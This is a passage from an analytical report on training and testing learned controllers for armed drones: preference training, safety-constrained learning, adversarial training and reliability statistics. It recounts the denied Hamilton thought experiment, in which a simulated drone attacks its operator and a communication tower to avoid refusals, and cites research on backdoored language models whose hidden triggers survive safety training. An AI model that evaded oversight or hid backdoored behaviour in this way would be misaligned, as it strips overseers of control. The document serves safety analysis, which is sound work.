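The method also depends on people judging the clips correctly. In one experiment described by Casper and colleagues, people compared flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because the viewers couldn't distinguish this from moving towards the object. In another study they cite, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a language model.

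Drone clips also leave out information that annotators need. Merk and colleagues note that their annotator could see the shape of a manoeuvre but not how fast the drone was rotating or how much energy it was using, and that the judgement depended on the viewing angle. The consequences of a decision may also come after the clip ends. If a clip shows a drone turning towards a vehicle, an annotator with no better information than the drone cannot tell whether the vehicle is an army truck or a bus that the recogniser has mislabelled. Annotators who work from the same glare-filled image may well make the same mistake and reward it.

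More annotators would help with careless slips, which tend to cancel out, but not with mistakes that annotators share because they all see the same view. A simulator can supply the missing information, because its designers know which vehicle is the bus. The designers can then write the penalty directly, and may not need preferences for this part of the task.

### When use differs from training

Casper and colleagues point out that a policy can also fail in use even if its rewards were correct throughout training. Suppose that every army truck in the training scenes is on a dirt road and every civilian vehicle is on tarmac. A policy that attacks whatever is on a dirt road would collect the same reward as one that can tell army trucks from civilian vehicles, and comparing clips from those scenes could not tell the two policies apart. The difference would appear only in other scenes, for example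 if the first policy attacked a tractor on a farm track.

In war, an enemy can also create such differences on purpose, so a scene that had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in training may come up every day in use. Casper and colleagues note that even policies that outplay humans can fail badly against opponents trained to exploit them. They think better methods within preference training could address this weakness, but that failure under changed conditions is more fundamental and needs safeguards beyond preference training.

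### When errors can be corrected afterwards

Preference training is still useful, because in most of its applications a few bad outputs do little harm. In 2021 Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, called a situation *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, and only the average counts, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

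Under that assumption, developers don't have to anticipate rare cases. When conditions change, the system does badly until its developers collect the new cases, judge them and retrain it. Each mistake does little harm, so the total harm from learning this way stays small. Developers still have to find a good enough reward, which is hard but doesn't require the system to be right the first time.

To state the argument mathematically, let ρ be the largest loss that one decision can cause, k the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from a given result, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that pursues the right aims, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the loss per decision then shrinks towards zero as T grows. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for some simple learning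 problems. Christiano gave reasons to expect something similar for neural networks, but no proof.

For a million decisions, with k = 100 and the constant set to 1, the bound is 100,000ρ. This is tolerable if ρ is the harm from a clumsy sentence in a chatbot's reply, since it averages a tenth of a clumsy sentence per reply. But if ρ is the harm from destroying a bus full of people, the bound permits harm equivalent to destroying 100,000 full buses.

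The first premise, that no small number of decisions matters much, is false for weapons. Retraining a controller after it strikes a bus may prevent another such strike, but it cannot undo the harm to the passengers. Christiano introduced the premise to separate the problem of finding a good reward from the problem of preventing catastrophes. He left the second problem open and did not claim that the premise holds everywhere.

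The assumption that mistakes are corrected quickly may also fail for armed drones. If 1,000 drones fly on the same evening, all of them may act before anyone has learned from the first mistake. A drone without a radio sends back no record of what it hit, so the people who retrain the network may never find out about its mistakes.

Many of a drone's decisions are still low-stakes. Drifting half a metre while hovering over an empty test range does no harm, and a crash in a drone race breaks a few parts. Preference training could reasonably shape how smoothly a drone flies, as long as something else keeps it from hitting people. The decision to strike is different because it cannot be undone.

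### Do these limits matter if pilots have them too?

A defender of learned controllers could reply that nobody can train on every situation. Writing the reward by hand doesn't make rare scenes appear in training either, and human pilots, who also meet scenes they have never seen, have attacked the wrong vehicle too.

Every policy that learns from samples can be missing a critical scene from its training, not only those trained on preferences. Hand-written rewards do have one advantage. A rule that subtracts points for striking any civilian vehicle covers a bus in low sun even if no bus has yet appeared in training, so the penalty already applies when designers add the bus to the simulator. The policy still has to practise on that scene before the rule affects its behaviour.

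Nobody seems to have published the facts needed to compare learned controllers with pilots. A pilot brings knowledge from outside flight training, including what a bus is and why people ride in one, and may hesitate when a scene looks strange. Pilots also differ from one another, so they are less likely than copies of one network to make the same mistake at the same time. But unlike software, pilots get tired and frightened. If a learned controller had a lower measured rate of wrongful strikes than pilots in the same conditions, its imperfect training would be a weak reason to reject it. Someone would have to measure that rate, though, because a good score in preference training does not establish it.

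### What simulation can repair

A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so errors made there are reversible and training itself is low-stakes. Simulation also weakens the missing-scene calculation, because designers don't have to wait for a rare scene to come up. They can place a bus among army trucks at dusk in every tenth flight, so that the scene appears about 10,000 times in 100,000 flights.

This works only for hazards that somebody has thought of and can model. The accelerometer fault in TU Delft's racing drone was discovered only when the real aircraft crashed. More practice in a simulator that omits a hazard does not prepare the policy for it.

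The argument about reversible errors also stops applying once the drone leaves the simulator. Developers can correct the mistakes they see in training because the stakes there are low, but a catastrophic strike would happen later, when the same network controls an actual weapon.

In the quadcopter experiment, Merk and colleagues added a bonus to the reward wherever their reward models disagreed, to encourage the policy to try things that the annotator could then judge. This is a good way to learn in a simulator, but disagreement between the models would be a reason for an armed drone to hold back.

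### Searching for failures on purpose

The most promising reply is that developers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them. In *adversarial training*, people or programs look for inputs on which a system fails, and developers then train the system on those inputs. If the search quickly finds a one-in-a-million scene, developers can make that scene common in the training data.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested this at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They defined high-stakes reliability as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in use while still performing well on average. They deliberately chose a harmless test case. A language model had to add a sentence to a story, and the "catastrophe" was a sentence in which a character got hurt.

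A second network, the classifier, checked each sentence and rejected any that it scored as too likely to describe an injury. The team trained it on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier failed to reject. In the second, a language model paraphrased these examples to produce thousands more. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most effect on the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

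The training made the classifier's failures harder to find. Without the tool, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 44 minutes in the final one. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes to 26. The injuries that the final classifier missed also tended to be less blatant.

The team found no improvement on ordinary text. The classifier missed two of 2,447 injurious excerpts, about one in 1,200, both before and after adversarial training. With so few misses, the test could not have detected a modest change. The low rate came mainly from a very cautious threshold, which also led the classifier to reject about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. A story generator can try another sentence when one is rejected, but a missile defence that was equally cautious about firing would ignore about a quarter of real threats, which would defeat its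 purpose.

According to *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research originally aimed to build a system that never produced an injurious sentence as far as anyone could tell, and the project did not achieve this. The result does not prove that the approach must fail, since the language models of 2022 were weak by current standards. But contractors with a simple tool could beat the final classifier in under half an hour, and an army could spend months looking for a weakness in a weapon.

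Dung and Mai cite a later study of language models, published in 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues, who gave models a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour. Preference training, further training on good answers and adversarial training could together fail to remove the behaviour. An adversary who never tries the right trigger sees a well-behaved system.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which Dung and Mai quote, found progress in making general-purpose AI models safer but concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". Preference training is a standard part of developing many of these models, though they are not drone controllers.

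Adversarial search may work better for drones than it did for stories in one respect. Ziegler and colleagues needed people to decide whether each sentence described an injury, whereas a simulator can detect a strike on a bus automatically, so a program could try millions of scenes without human help. But the search would find only failures that the simulator can represent, and finishing it would not show that no failures remain.

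For these reasons, Casper and colleagues and Dung and Mai recommend several layers of protection that fail under different conditions. Preference training and adversarial training in the same simulator do not qualify, because both miss whatever the simulator leaves out. A hand-written rule that blocks attacks outside a marked area can also fail, for instance if the position estimate drifts, but it does not depend on anyone having sampled the right scene.

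## Training with safety limits built in

Designers who can define a harm in advance, such as hitting a pillar, can write it into training instead of relying on people's comparisons of clips. They can add it as a penalty in the reward or set a separate limit on how much harm the policy may do. A penalty is simpler, but its size is largely a guess, and a bad guess can produce a policy that gets a high reward by behaving in ways nobody wanted.

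### When the reward is wrong

A reward is *misspecified* if maximising it produces behaviour its designers don't want. The best-known story about a misspecified reward in a weapon describes events that never happened. At a conference in London in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving final approval. According to PolitiFact's account of the story, training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone attacked the operator who refused permission. After further training stopped it from attacking the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used.

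On 2 June 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment," according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*.

The story is therefore not evidence about any real system, but its reasoning is plausible. If a drone scores a point for each site it destroys and nothing for obeying, it misses a point whenever the operator refuses a strike, so training would favour any action that prevents refusals. This could happen only in a simulator where the drone can attack the operator and keep scoring afterwards. Penalising that attack would still leave the drone other ways to prevent refusals, such as destroying the tower that relays the operator's orders.

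In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drones to fly smoothly towards a goal in a room with four pillars, with a penalty for getting too close to a pillar. They multiplied the penalty by a fixed weight and tested each policy on the same 10,240 flights. With a weight of 4, the drone reached its goal every time but went through a pillar on 99.23% of flights. The simulator let it carry on after a collision, and the brief penalty lowered its score less than a detour would have. With a weight of 32, it hit a pillar on only 0.29% of flights but reached the goal on just 19.4%.

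### A limit instead of a price

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the harm out of the reward. The designer defines a *cost*, for example 1 for a flight with a collision and 0 for any other, and picks a limit d. The problem is then:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. The usual way to solve it is with a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which acts as a price that changes during training. The training program looks for a policy that maximises reward − λ × cost. After each batch of simulated flights it measures the average cost and updates the price, which may not fall below zero:

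new λ = old λ + η × (measured cost − d)

The parameter η sets how fast the penalty λ changes. Suppose the limit d is 0.01, η is 100 and λ is 8, and 5% of the flights in a batch end in a collision. The penalty rises by 100 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 4, so in the next batch each collision subtracts 12 points instead of 8. Once fewer than 1% of flights end in a collision, the penalty falls and the policy can fly faster. If training goes well, λ settles where the policy just meets the limit. The designer chooses the acceptable rate of harm, which is a proper safety decision, and the program sets the penalty.

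When Tan and colleagues let the weight adjust automatically in this way, the drone reached every goal and hit a pillar on 0.44% of flights. The final weight was 2.29, lower than the fixed weight that led to collisions on nearly every flight. The weight had started at 8, so the policy may have learned to go round pillars while it was high and kept doing so as it fell.

A limit can also be misspecified. The team tested an existing method that limits the total cost over a whole flight. With a limit of 40, the drone reached 97.7% of its goals but hit a pillar on 92.75% of flights. Passing through a pillar takes only a moment, so it adds little to the total. The team's own method instead limits something close to the cost of the worst moment in each flight.

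They also prove that, under certain assumptions, training keeps returning to policies that meet the limit or exceed it by an arbitrarily small amount. The proof covers the simulated flights used in training. On the test flights, the cost averaged 0.571, above the training limit of 0.35, probably because those flights were harder. The proof also doesn't restrict how often the drone can break the limit during training, which is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable outside one.

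### One disaster in every hundred flights

*SteinGate* (2026) points out that a limit on average cost lets a policy offset rare catastrophic failures with many safe runs. Suppose each disaster has a cost of 1 and the limit is an average cost of 0.01 per flight. A policy that causes one disaster in every hundred flights has an average cost of 0.01, so it meets the limit. If the cost is the number of deaths instead, a policy that kills 100 people on one flight in 10,000 also meets it.

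Lowering the limit to 0.000001 would allow only one disaster in a million flights, but the program has to measure the disaster rate, and it can't measure such a low rate quickly. Suppose the policy's true rate is one disaster in 100,000 flights, ten times the limit, and each batch has 10,000 flights. About 90% of batches will contain no disaster, and after each of those the program slightly lowers the penalty for disasters. The penalty still rises over enough batches, but the program has only one disaster per 100,000 flights to learn from.

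Staging known dangerous scenes more often speeds this up, but a scene missing from the simulator still has a measured cost of zero. *BCPPO* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to train several cost predictors on the same flights and penalise actions on which they disagree. It explicitly does not treat the disagreement as the probability of a disaster.

### Averaging the worst cases

Risk-averse training limits how bad the worst outcomes are, instead of limiting the average outcome. The most common measure is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average outcome across the worst flights, such as the worst 5%.

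Suppose policy A scrapes something on every flight, at a cost of 1, while policy B flies 99 flights in a hundred perfectly and has an accident costing 100 on the remaining one. Both have an average cost of 1, so a limit on average cost can't separate them. CVaR, here the average cost of the worst 5% of flights, is 1 for A and 20 for B (one flight costing 100 and four costing 0), so a limit of 5 on CVaR allows A and rules out B. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) showed how to train under such a limit with a Lagrange multiplier in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*.

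This helps much less when the disaster is very rare. If B's accident happens once in a million flights, its CVaR is 100 × 0.000001 / 0.05 = 0.002, far below the limit. Whenever accidents are rarer than the chosen tail and all other flights have zero cost, CVaR equals the average cost divided by the size of the tail, so limiting it in this example is the same as setting a limit on average cost that is twenty times stricter. The designer could shrink the tail to the worst flight in a million, but the program would then need millions of flights to include even a few such flights.

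In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) find that estimates based on counting violations or averaging the worst cases become unreliable when violations are rare. They instead use Cantelli's inequality, which limits the chance of a cost at least k standard deviations above the mean to 1/(1 + k²). The mean and standard deviation come from all flights, so the estimate stays stable if most flights have some cost, such as a penalty for passing near an obstacle. But the bound is loose. Limiting the chance to about 1% takes a margin of ten standard deviations, and limiting it to one in a million takes about 1,000. A disaster that never occurred in training also has no effect on the mean or standard deviation.

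### Learning the cost from people

Developers can combine limits with preference training when the harm is hard to define. *Safe RLHF* (2023) does this for language models. It uses human judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost below a limit.

People judge which of two answers is safer and label each one safe or unsafe. According to *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the training formula pushes the cost model's scores above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. This gives the model a fixed boundary between safe and unsafe, which comparisons alone don't provide.

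A limit on average cost can permit harmful answers, because safe answers have negative costs that offset them. If five safe answers each have a cost of −1 and one harmful answer has a cost of 5, the average is zero, so a limit of zero permits one harmful answer in six. The size of a terrible answer's positive cost still depends on comparisons, which are poor evidence of how much worse a disaster is.

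Some later methods replace the limit on average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two: HC-RLHF, which aims for a high-confidence statistical guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. Both are improvements, but any such guarantee covers only situations like those sampled and only harms that the cost model recognizes.

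### Training for a range of possible drones

The limits described so far hold for the simulated drone, but the real one will differ from it. One remedy is to vary the simulator at random, as the TU Delft racing team did, so that the policy learns to do well on average over the variants. *Robust training* is stricter because it scores a policy on the variant where it does worst, out of a stated set. A policy that always crashes on one of 100 simulated drones and never on the other 99 has an average crash rate of 1%, which may look acceptable, but robust training would score it on the one drone where its crash rate is 100%.

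The set can be defined as every model whose predictions differ from the simulator's by no more than a stated error. If the real drone is in the set, a policy that meets its limit for every model in the set will also meet it on the real drone. Training with random variation provides some evidence that the policy copes with differences, but no such guarantee. The drawback of robust training is that a policy cautious enough to be safe on a badly mistuned drone may fly a normal one slowly.

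Training can also exploit errors in the simulator. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulators learned from data, warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the simulator predicts too optimistically. For example, if a simulator underestimates the turbulence behind a drone, a policy that flies close behind other drones will do very well in simulation but worse in real flight.

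Tan and colleagues measured such a gap by moving their policy to a second, more detailed simulator. Over 100 flights, the deepest intrusion into an obstacle averaged 18.8 millimetres, up from 0.1, and the worst was 97 millimetres. They propose making the obstacles slightly too large during training. A real drone cut 8 centimetres into an obstacle's outline on one leg of a twelve-leg course.

### Why trial and error needs a safe place to start

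Learning on the real aircraft could correct the simulator's errors, but mistakes there have real consequences. Liaw and Plaut (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell problem" in *Learning When Not to Learn*. A learner has two actions, one with unlimited benefits and one with unlimited harm, and doesn't know which is which. It can find out only by trying one, and a single try may be fatal.

Most reinforcement-learning theory avoids the problem of catastrophic failure by assuming that every mistake is recoverable. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops that assumption. It shows that an agent guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any computable environment has to keep trying everything. With probability 1, the agent will therefore either be destroyed or lose so much of its power to act that it can no longer even destroy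 itself. The result assumes that no course of action brings almost the maximum reward forever. No drone controller is such an agent, because its designers rule out most possibilities beforehand, as the result shows they must.

Safe-exploration methods differ mainly in what must be known before training. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) requires at least one control setting known to be safe and a condition from which the system can be reset. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), the learner chooses only among control laws that engineers have already certified. If the engineers' model of the aircraft is right, each law keeps a hovering quadcopter within set bounds, so the learner can try them freely during training and afterwards.

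In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start with a cautious policy that meets the cost limit for every model within a stated error of the simulator. A new policy then controls the real machine. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the cautious policy took over after that action. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over immediately. Wendl, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the limit holds in every episode of learning, which is a much stronger guarantee than one about the finished policy. However, the limit is on average cost, and the proof assumes known bounds on how sharply the machine's behaviour and the costs can change.

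A learner can also ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, in general, a learner that doesn't keep asking a mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, both the rate of questions and the extra risk compared with the mentor shrink towards zero. Their proof assumes that an action the mentor approves in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. This assumption is dangerous if the drone's recogniser rates a bus in low sun as very similar to an army truck. Jamming can also prevent the drone from contacting its mentor.

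Liaw and Plaut's learner has no mentor but can always abstain without penalty. This assumption suits an attack drone better than a missile defence. They also prove that if every situation is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can safely learn when acting would be beneficial, so the learner has to abstain every time.

### A comparison on a simulated quadcopter

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) compared eight methods on a simulated quadcopter that had to follow a vertical loop under a three-metre ceiling. The top of the loop was at 3.5 metres, so following it exactly would break the limit. They trained each method ten times from different random starts and flew each policy 1,000 times. The table leaves out a variant of their own method.

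| Method | Flights that broke the ceiling | Typical distance from the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Small fixed penalty | 52.7% | 1.00 m |
| Large fixed penalty | 0.1% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrange multiplier | 41.4% | 1.94 m |
| CPO, which restricts each training update | 30.0% | 10.62 m |
| CBF-RL, with commands corrected in flight | 0% | 3.71 m |
| MPS, with commands corrected in flight | 0% | 1.99 m |
| Yun and colleagues' method, with commands corrected in flight | 0% | 0.59 m |

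The two methods designed to meet a cost limit, the Lagrange multiplier and CPO, exceeded it on about a third of flights or more. Results also depended heavily on chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 100% for the share of safe flights in a typical Lagrange multiplier run.

The large fixed penalty did far better, which seems to contradict Tan and colleagues, whose adjustable weight beat the fixed ones. But Tan and colleagues also tested an older fixed penalty with a differently shaped cost. With that penalty, the drone avoided every collision and reached every goal, though it flew less efficiently. When they doubled the number of pillars and moved them closer together, the drone reached only 58.3% of goals with the older penalty, against 99.0% with their own method. In both comparisons the researchers' own method did well, as usually happens. Together, the comparisons suggest that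 a well-chosen penalty can be as safe as an explicit limit in the conditions it was tuned for.

The zeros in the table come from the final layer in Yun and colleagues' method, not from what the networks learned. This layer changes any command that would leave the drone no safe way back to steady flight. When they removed the layer after training, the share of safe flights fell from 100% to 0%. When they added it only after training, every flight was safe, but the drone followed the loop 41–45% less accurately than when the network was trained with the layer in place.

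The guarantee also assumes that the drone's equations of motion are known exactly, as they were in this simulation. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for a filter that learns a model of the motion from data. On a simulated quadcopter following a path, the filter cut the violation rate from 12.55% to 0.40%. On two simulated running robots, none of the methods tested reliably kept to a speed limit.

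## Testing: how many trials without failure are enough

Safety limits in training don't show how often the finished policy will fail, so testers have to run it many times and count the failures. If failures must be very rare, the best possible result is a long run of trials without one. The length needed depends on the failure rate the testers want to rule out. For the rates that matter with weapons, this often means more trials than anyone can carry out.

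### The rule of three

A policy that fails once in 100 flights has a 37% chance of completing 100 flights without a failure, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence that a policy is any better than that. If each trial independently has a probability p of failure, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want a policy with failure rate p to have only a 5% chance of passing, which gives:

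(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p independent trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It approximates the exact formula, ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p.

To support a limit of one disaster in 1,000,000 engagements, testers would need about 3 million engagements without a disaster. The 14,000 drones that the Pentagon ordered from Neros would each have to fly about 214 test attacks to reach that total. The airliner limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would require 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night.

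Here, 95% confidence means that a drone with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that a drone that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. A drone with a failure rate below the limit can still fail the test. If its true rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3/p trials without a failure, and if its rate is a tenth of the limit, it has a 74% chance. A maker who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a drone with a failure rate many times lower than the limit.

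If the drone fails once, the test can continue, but it needs more trials. There must be enough in total that a drone whose failure rate is exactly the limit, p, would have only a 5% chance of failing at most once. If x is the average number of failures such a drone would have, then e^(−x) × (1 + x) = 0.05, which gives x ≈ 4.7. The required number of trials therefore rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

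| Failures seen | Trials needed | For 1 in 1,000,000 engagements | For 1 in a billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 3.0 million | 340,000 years |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 4.7 million | 540,000 years |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 6.3 million | 720,000 years |
| 3 | 7.8/p | 7.8 million | 880,000 years |

These figures hold only if the tester chooses the number of trials in advance. Suppose an army plans 3 million trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to a total of 4.7 million, hoping not to see another. A drone whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and it will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

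### Why testing alone can't reach the strictest limits

Butler and Finelli (1993) worked out these consequences for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for 1,141,550 years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a reliable estimate of the failure rate. Waiting for three would take 342 years.

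They also examined whether engineers could avoid long tests by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the trend in the failure rate. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years because the remaining bugs cause failures so rarely.

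*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows the same diminishing returns in tests of a military command and control system. Total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

They also give a simple rule for someone who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

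t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. The same formula gives a rough forecast for attacks. If a drone completes 100,000 test attacks without a disaster and an army then launches two million attacks, the chance of having no disaster is 100,000 / 2,100,000, or about 5%. This forecast is pessimistic because engineers nearly always know something else about the drone, but the test record alone doesn't justify a more optimistic one.

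The best-known version of the argument is *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study of self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock (2016). To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing that the cars do no worse on injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without one, or two months.

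Testing can therefore quickly establish how often common failures occur, such as a drone losing its position estimate or clipping a tree. Many fatal accidents presumably begin with such smaller failures, but a drone with few of them could still have a rare fault that leads straight to a wrongful strike.

Backups don't remove the need for long tests either, because separately written programs can fail together. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing a designer's claim that two versions rarely fail together takes as long as testing one very reliable system.

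According to Littlewood and Strigini, civil aviation's software guidelines set no failure rate for software, because no available method could verify one, and ask instead for good practice and documentation. In the early 1990s, British nuclear guidance did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A tester can support that figure with 30,000 trials without failure, but the plant then needs other protection to bring its overall risk lower. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

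### How prior evidence can shorten the test

Before testing a drone, engineers have read the design, analysed parts of it and flown it in simulation. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which gives the probabilities of different failure rates based on what is known before the trials, and updates those probabilities after each trial.

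A test without failures provides little evidence for distinguishing one very low failure rate from another, so the answer depends heavily on the prior. An assessor who picks a convenient distribution for the prior may add assumptions that nobody can defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from the assessor, mainly a single statement such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below one in ten million". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

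If θ is the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and the assessor wants to show that the rate is at most p, a larger number, then after n clean trials the guaranteed confidence is:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula puts the good possibilities at the worst rate the statement allows, ε, and the bad ones just above p, where a clean test is least able to expose them. Suppose the limit p is one disaster in a million engagements and the engineers aimed for ε of one in ten million. An assessor who starts 90% confident that they succeeded needs about 830,000 clean trials to reach 95% confidence in the limit, instead of 3 million. At 80% the number is 1.7 million. At 50% it is 3.3 million, more than the rule of three demands. (The two kinds of confidence have different meanings, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so this comparison is only rough.)

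The method reduces the amount of testing needed, but only when prior confidence is strong. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes that it can reduce testing to a feasible amount if confidence is already relatively high. Someone therefore has to justify 90% confidence in a one-in-ten-million failure rate before the trials begin.

Zhao and colleagues describe what could justify confidence that a system has no dangerous faults. An assessor could find out what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. Formal proofs and simulated trials without failures could add support. Zhao and colleagues' strongest candidate for such confidence is a separate safety system that does something simple, such as stopping a car. It need not contain a trained network, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods.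 On a drone, the equivalent might be a short hand-written check that blocks attacks outside a marked area. If the position estimate is right, this check could justify strong confidence that the drone won't strike outside the area, but it wouldn't justify any confidence about which vehicle the drone will strike inside it.

A developer's good reputation is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, the probability that it succeeds in the next one, given no other information, is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight earlier products that all met the limit, and it could take years of heavy use to learn whether even one did. Drones with learned controllers have nothing like that history. In wartime, the people who state the prior confidence may also want the drone in service, and the formula can't correct an inflated prior.

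A more cautious approach is to gain the evidence in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a proposal for self-driving cars called confidence bootstrapping. A small fleet operates first, and as it builds a safe record, the method supports predictions of longer safe operation and the fleet can expand. Starting small limits the harm from an early mistake. With an armed drone, though, the people at risk in the first stage have not agreed to take part in a trial.

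### Assumptions behind the count

The trials must be independent. If a rare haze makes every drone fail at once, 3 million engagements over 1,000 evenings are in effect only 1,000 trials. If no drone fails, the army can claim only that such a haze occurs on fewer than about three evenings in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this problem for self-driving cars, counting each mile as a trial. For the same number of failures, a car needs more additional testing if the failures were consecutive than if they were scattered, because consecutive failures suggest that one mile's outcome affects the next.

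The trials must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same software can fail at very different rates at different sites, and that nobody knew how to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. A million attacks without a failure over a desert test range are therefore weak evidence of how often the controller would fail over a town. Salako and Muhammad illustrate how narrowly a careful tester might define the conditions. They count only decisions made in one setting, such as a city junction with traffic lights, by day, in dry weather, at 10–15 metres per second, with one version of the software.

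Testers must also be able to recognise a failure. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a monitor either lets a car proceed or makes it brake. If the car brakes and nothing happens, analysts cannot observe whether braking was necessary, so they have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. A weapons tester has the same problem whenever an operator aborts a test attack. If the tester records every abort as a success, the drone's record will omit the errors that the operator caught.

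The record also needs to distinguish between types of failure. In missile defence, a wrongful shot and a missed threat are different disasters with different limits, but a log that counts only "failures" combines them. Salako and Muhammad prove bounds for records with and without this detail, and find that claims based on the less detailed records can be dangerously optimistic even when they are meant to be cautious.

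The system must stay the same throughout the trials, because retraining a network can change its behaviour anywhere, including in scenes it used to handle well. Suppose an army can fly 10,000 test attacks a day. It needs 300 days to reach 3 million, but if it retrains the recogniser every 30 days, no version gets more than 300,000 trials. That supports a failure-rate limit of one in 100,000 at best. The developers can replay the old tests on each new version, but if they have trained it on the failures those tests exposed, a good score no longer predicts how it will do on new scenes.

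Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bad fix can make even ordinary software worse by any amount, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards. Zhao and colleagues treat a thorough retraining, or a move to another country, as a change in the failure rate. Their method can carry some evidence across the change if the assessor can justify a belief about how the old and new rates are related. A separate safety system that prevents most accidents and never changes would help, because the overall rate might then stay roughly constant while the network changes. They call the constant rate a first approximation, since retraining also changes which errors the safety system has to catch.

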